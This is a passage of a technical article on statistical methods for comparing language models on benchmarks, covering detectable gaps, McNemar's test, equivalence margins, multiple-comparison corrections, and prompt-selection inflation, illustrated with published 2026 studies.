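An evaluator planning a comparison doesn't yet know σ². Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the variance of the item differences is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. The standard error of a paired gap is then about the same as that of a single accuracy. The table uses this rule to give the minimum detectable gap, in percentage points, for four benchmarks.

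| Benchmark | Items | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Wang explains the rule by assuming that a model's chance of success varies across items according to a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which puts most items near 0% or 100%. Half of the variance of a single sampled answer is then prediction noise. If another model has the same chance of success on every item, subtracting the scores cancels the data noise but leaves both models' prediction noise, which adds up to p(1 − p). Greedy decoding has little prediction noise, so this explanation doesn't directly apply. The rule can still hold at low temperature, as it did in Wang's measurements on CRUXEval.

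The rule amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores. Kotawala's 40 comparisons agree with this on average, since pairing typically reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. This factor measures only the advantage of pairing over not pairing. Kotawala presents it as an improvement over Miller's formula, which he describes as unpaired, but Miller derives that formula for paired comparisons.

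Individual pairs of models can be far from the average. On MMLU-Pro, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz disagree on 26% of items, close to the 23% that Wang's rule predicts, but the two leading calme models disagree on only 3%, where the rule predicts 20%. Using the rule for the calme models would make the minimum detectable gap about 2.6 times too large. Item scores from a pilot, or from similar models on the same benchmark, give a better estimate of the disagreement rate.

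Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives only about half the required number of items. The shortcut multiplies a sample-size formula based on one model's variance by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. This leaves out a factor of two, because the variance of the difference includes both models' variances. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 items, but the shortcut gives 515. With 515 items, the test would have about 51% power instead of 80%.

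*Music I Care About* (2026), which tests how well language models perceive music, measured the detectable gap directly. It drew ten random subsets of questions at each of six sizes, then shifted the models' scores to create known gaps. The smallest gap that was significant for every pair of models was 30 points with 15 questions, 8 points with 150 and 2 points with 1,500. For models with 50% accuracy, Wang's rule gives 36, 11 and 3.6 points. The measured gaps are probably smaller because each test combined ten subsets, whereas an evaluator who runs one benchmark has only one.

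### Gaps on public leaderboards

The gap was unresolved in 11 of Kotawala's 40 comparisons between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, meaning the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| More than 15 points | 6 | 0 |

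The benchmarks resolved every gap above 5 points but none of 2 points or less. These cut-offs reflect the benchmarks' sizes, which range from about 1,200 to 10,000 items, and how often the models disagreed.

On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved. Two of those four show that detecting a gap takes far more items when the models disagree more often. CalmeRys-78B-Orpo led calme-2.4-rys-78b by 0.10 points and disagreed with it on 52 items, so detecting that gap would take about 34,000 items. Arcee-Blitz led Homer-Qwen2.5-72B by 0.08 points but disagreed with it on 2,888 items, so detecting that gap would take about 2.7 million.

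A gap must be larger to count as resolved than to be statistically significant. It is resolved only if it is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 or less. The 0.86-point gap between ultiima-72B-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-72B has a p-value of 0.007, so it is significant at the 5% level but unresolved. Resolving it would take 13,086 items, and MMLU-Pro has 12,032.

Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, his measure contains no information beyond the p-value. It is more useful for planning the next benchmark than for judging an existing result. Even for planning, the required number of items is uncertain because it depends on the observed gap. When he resampled the items, four of the seven gaps of 2 points or less remained unresolved throughout a 90% range.

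The formula works well on real scores. Kotawala took three pairs with gaps between 6.3 and 10.1 points, used the formula to compute the number of items each needed, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples. With 20% fewer items it detected the gap in 69% to 72%, and with 20% more in 88% to 89%.

Benchmarks for AI agents are often much smaller, because each task is expensive to run. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) analysed 34 runs of software agents on 48 repair tasks from SWE-bench. The best run cost $171, and another that cost $34 solved seven fewer tasks. This gap of 14.6 points was not significant after a correction for multiple testing. McNemar's exact test needs at least six discordant items, all favouring the same agent, to reach significance, so no gap below 6/48, or 12.5 points, can be significant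 on these tasks. By Wang's rule, 80% power requires a gap of about 20 points.

A benchmark can also be too small to rank systems that rarely disagree. *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests routing decisions in twelve languages, has 322 items in its main comparison. Its five best systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average. At the stricter significance level of 1%, the minimum detectable gap among them is 3.6 points, but the largest observed gap is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, so *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language.

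### Detecting a drop of 0.3 points

A benchmark can detect very small gaps if it has enough items and the two models rarely disagree. Researchers at Amazon used this to check whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. A compressed model usually gets the same items right as the original, so few items are discordant and σ² is small.

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3 70B on 20,282 items from five benchmarks, before and after reducing the numbers the model stores and uses for attention to 8 bits. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points, and the two versions disagreed on 4.18% of items. The formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 0.40 points. If the versions had disagreed as often as Wang's rule predicts, the minimum would have been almost 1 point.

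Their one-sided form of McNemar's exact test, which tests only for a loss of accuracy, gave a p-value of 0.025 for this drop. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, so the result is borderline. They say their tests can "confidently" attribute drops of 0.3 points to real degradation, which is too strong for this case. If the true drop is 0.29 points, their test would detect it on only about 65% of new sets of items. Another compressed version of the same model had the same rate of disagreement but a drop of 0.61 points, with a p-value of 0.00001, so there is little doubt that its drop is real.

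Kübler and colleagues also reran Llama-3.1 8B uncompressed on different hardware and software. Numerical noise alone changed the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of items, but their tests didn't flag any of these reruns. Telling a worse model from a noisy one requires checking whether the changes go mostly in one direction, because the number of changed scores alone can't distinguish them.

Since the test uses only discordant items, Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out items whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3 and dropped the items whose score never changed. This removed almost half of the benchmark but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 items on which the original and an 8-bit version disagreed. The shorter test takes less compute to run on each new compressed version. However, it gives a larger gap than the full benchmark, so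 an evaluator shouldn't report that gap as the loss of accuracy.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A significance test that finds no gap between two models may have had little chance of detecting one. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026) compared 19 models on matching 546 descriptions of patients' symptoms to one of five medical specialties. XLM-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, was right on 86.3% of them, and a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, was right on 85.0%. Only one of the two was right on 69 items, XLM-RoBERTa on 38 and the support vector machine on 31. The difference had a p-value of 0.47, and Ali and colleagues call the simpler model "statistically indistinguishable" and a defensible, cheaper alternative.

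It may be a good alternative, but the p-value doesn't establish that. The 95% interval for XLM-RoBERTa's lead runs from about −1.7 to +4.3 points, and a gap of 4 points could matter to a hospital.

To support a claim of no difference, an evaluator has to state a margin, m, and treat any gap smaller than m in either direction as no difference. The standard method, two one-sided tests, checks whether the data rule out both a gap of +m or more and a gap of −m or less. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the evaluator can claim that the true gap lies within the margin. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the 90% interval for the gap, which leaves out 5% on each side, lies entirely between −m and +m.

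The 1,000-item comparison shows how this differs from testing for a gap. With a margin of 3 points:

| | 45 discordant items | 105 discordant items |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Significantly different from zero | Yes | No |
| 90% interval | +0.4 to +2.6 | −0.2 to +3.2 |
| Equivalent within 3 points | Yes | No |

The two models with a significant gap also qualify as equivalent, because their gap is probably real but almost certainly smaller than 3 points. For the other pair, the data support neither a difference nor equivalence.

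*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the margin m before seeing the data and basing it on something practical, such as a service agreement. It uses a 95% interval, which is stricter. It also describes a one-sided version, non-inferiority, for a cheaper model that only needs to be not much worse. This version requires the whole interval to lie above −m, with no upper limit.

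An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can always find one wide enough to contain the interval. In the case with 105 discordant items, the 90% interval lies within ±3.2 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins of this kind as exclusion bounds. The data rule out a gap larger than 3.2 points, which is worth reporting, but nobody had decided in advance that 3.2 points was negligible.

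Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated an equivalence margin in advance, and none came with the item scores a reader would need to test the claim. Equal accuracy does not establish equivalence. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed version, the two had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right.

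Singh also calculates how many items an equivalence claim needs. In one experiment, two methods of compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits scored 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 GSM8K items. The versions disagreed on 17.7% of items. For a margin of 2 points and 80% power, Singh uses

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × σ² / m²

which gives 2,730 items, assuming that the true gap is zero. This is too few. The formula allows for the chance of failing on one side of the margin, but when the true gap is zero, the observed gap can stray too far in either direction. With 2,730 items the power is only about 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives the intended 80%, and the requirement rises to about 3,780.

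The same correction applies to Singh's planning tables. At a typical rate of disagreement between a model and its compressed version, the tables give a required sample of 1,184 GSM8K items for a margin of 2 points. The corrected number is about 1,640, more than the 1,319 items in the test set. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many. These requirements increase if the true gap is not zero.

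### Many comparisons at once

A leaderboard of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten models were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, an average of 2.25 pairs would be significant by chance. The probability of at least one false positive would be about 63%. It would be 90% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in nine pairs.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.0011, which takes a gap of 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at 5% or less, however the tests are related. The correction also lowers power. Kotawala calculates that 45 comparisons need 2.14 times as many items as a single comparison to have the same power.

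The correction raises the number of unresolved pairs among his 40 comparisons from 11 to 14. One of the three additional pairs has a gap above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, he reports that the same four neighbouring pairs remain unresolved whether the correction covers nine pairs or all 45. With 45, however, a fifth pair is also unresolved. Resolving Reflection-70B's lead over Arcee-Blitz requires 5,787 items as a single comparison and about 12,400 after the correction, slightly more than the benchmark contains.

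Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and is never less powerful. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. An adjusted p-value can't be lower than the one before it. Ali and colleagues used it for four pairs of models on their medical descriptions:

| Comparison | Discordant items | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
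|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine and Bi-LSTM | 51 to 22 | 0.0010 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Gemini and Grok | 17 to 6 | 0.0347 | 3 | 0.104 |
| XLM-RoBERTa and Grok | 28 to 39 | 0.2218 | 2 | 0.444 |
| Support vector machine and XLM-RoBERTa | 31 to 38 | 0.4701 | 1 | 0.470 |

Gemini's 2.0-point lead over Grok is significant on its own but not after the correction. The paired bootstrap interval, +0.4 to +3.9 points, still excludes zero because Ali and colleagues adjusted the p-value but not the interval. To adjust a bootstrap interval for four comparisons by Bonferroni's method, an evaluator takes the 0.625th and 99.375th percentiles of the resampled gaps instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. Here, the lower end would fall to about −0.2 points.

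Even the adjusted p-value of 0.104 may be too low. Ali and colleagues picked Gemini and Grok, the highest and lowest scorers of the five large language models in the study, to show the spread. Their gap is therefore the largest of the ten between pairs of models, and a correction for ten tests would raise the p-value to 0.35. The models also ran at the default settings of their chat interfaces, so a rerun could change some answers. A correction for multiple tests works the same way for greedy scores.

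The borderline result in the Amazon study has the same problem, because Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed versions of various models. Holm's correction raises the p-value for the 0.29-point drop from 0.025 to about 0.18, while the six smallest p-values remain far below 0.05. Kübler and colleagues also flag a model if any one of three tests is significant. This could in theory raise the false positive rate for each model from 5% to 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

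When there are many pairs, researchers may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This allows a few false positives if there are many true ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from m tests, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the k smallest significant. Its standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, but tests on pairs that share a model don't always meet this condition.

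Srinivasan and Menzies used this procedure on seven agent benchmarks. On the 48 repair tasks, the two runs did not differ significantly in 40% of all pairs. The share was 22% on a programming benchmark with 307 tasks, and 100% on two benchmarks with 65 and 33 tasks. A less strict correction can't help much with so few tasks.

The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. A researcher who planned and reports only one comparison needs no correction, but a claim about the order of a whole leaderboard must correct for every pair of systems in it. Of the 78 pairs in *PolyRoute*, 55 differ significantly at the 1% level without a correction and 48 with Bonferroni's. Most of its ranking therefore survives, but seven of the differences are no longer significant.

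### Choosing the best prompt or checkpoint

Developers often try many prompts or checkpoints and report the highest score. Greedy decoding prevents them from choosing the luckiest random seed, but the highest score still partly reflects how well the chosen prompt or checkpoint happens to suit the benchmark's particular items, as well as the model's ability.

Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a developer tries each on the same 500 items. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the item scores for different prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the best of the ten will score about 2.4 points above its true accuracy on average. If the developer then tests the winner against another equally good prompt on the same items, the winner will score significantly higher about 14% of the time instead of 2.5%.

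*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures how much selection inflates scores in systems that improve their own prompts. In each round, a model is given the current instruction and four of its failures, then writes four new versions. The system scores them on a set of items that it reuses in every round. The inflation is measured as the difference between the winning score and accuracy on 600 separate items that are not used for selection. It matched the amount predicted from the noise.

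Testing a prompt on items that weren't used to choose it helps only if there are enough of those items. On the 600 items, the gain from a new prompt had a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, so the minimum detectable gain for one prompt was between 4 and 6 points. A developer can split a benchmark in advance, choose the prompt on one part and test it on the other, but the minimum detectable gain is then larger on each part than on the full benchmark.

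An ordinary bootstrap doesn't reveal the inflation if it resamples only the winner's scores. To include the selection, the developer can keep every prompt's item scores and, for each resample, pick the prompt that scores best on the drawn items and score it on the items left out. The average of those left-out scores over many resamples estimates how well trying ten prompts and keeping the best one works on new items. This doesn't help if someone wrote the prompts after studying the same items, because the left-out items had already influenced the prompts.

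### Testing again as a leaderboard grows

If an evaluator adds items to a benchmark in batches and repeats the significance test after each batch, two equally good models are more likely to appear different. The chance of at least one significant result rises from 5% with a single test to about 14% with five equally spaced tests and 19% with ten. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of items in advance and testing once.

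Kotawala describes an alternative that remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. In effect, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets, at fair odds, on which model will be right on the next discordant item. If the models are equally good, no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence of a real difference at the 5% level, whenever it happens.

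To avoid having to guess how much better one model is, the evaluator divides the money equally between 98 strategies. Each assumes a different probability θ, from 0.01 to 0.99 but leaving out 0.5, that model A wins a discordant item. After A has won b of them and B has won c, the total is the average of

θ^b × (1 − θ)^c / 0.5^(b + c)

over all the strategies. In the 1,000-item comparison, a split of 30 to 15 gives only about 2.2 units. The same split has a p-value of 0.025 in McNemar's test, so the freedom to look at any time comes at a high price. In Kotawala's simulations, the method needed about twice as many items as a single planned test to detect the same gap.

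This method roughly doubles the required number of items, which raises the number of unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs from four to five. The additional pair is again Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz. Kotawala writes that the pair's data don't reach the stricter threshold, but his published split of 1,680 to 1,454 gives about 79 units, well above 20. The method detects a difference between these two models, but it wouldn't detect a gap of that size reliably enough to meet the 80% standard.

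Adding models to a fixed set of items increases the number of pairs to compare. Ten models form 45 pairs and 20 models form 190, so the Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.0011 to 0.00026. A gap that was significant among ten models may no longer be significant among 20, even though neither model in the pair has changed. A leaderboard's maintainer can avoid this by setting a threshold at the start that is strict enough for the number of models the leaderboard is likely to include. No threshold corrects for developers who use their published scores to tune the next version to the same items, and measuring how much of their progress carries over requires new items.
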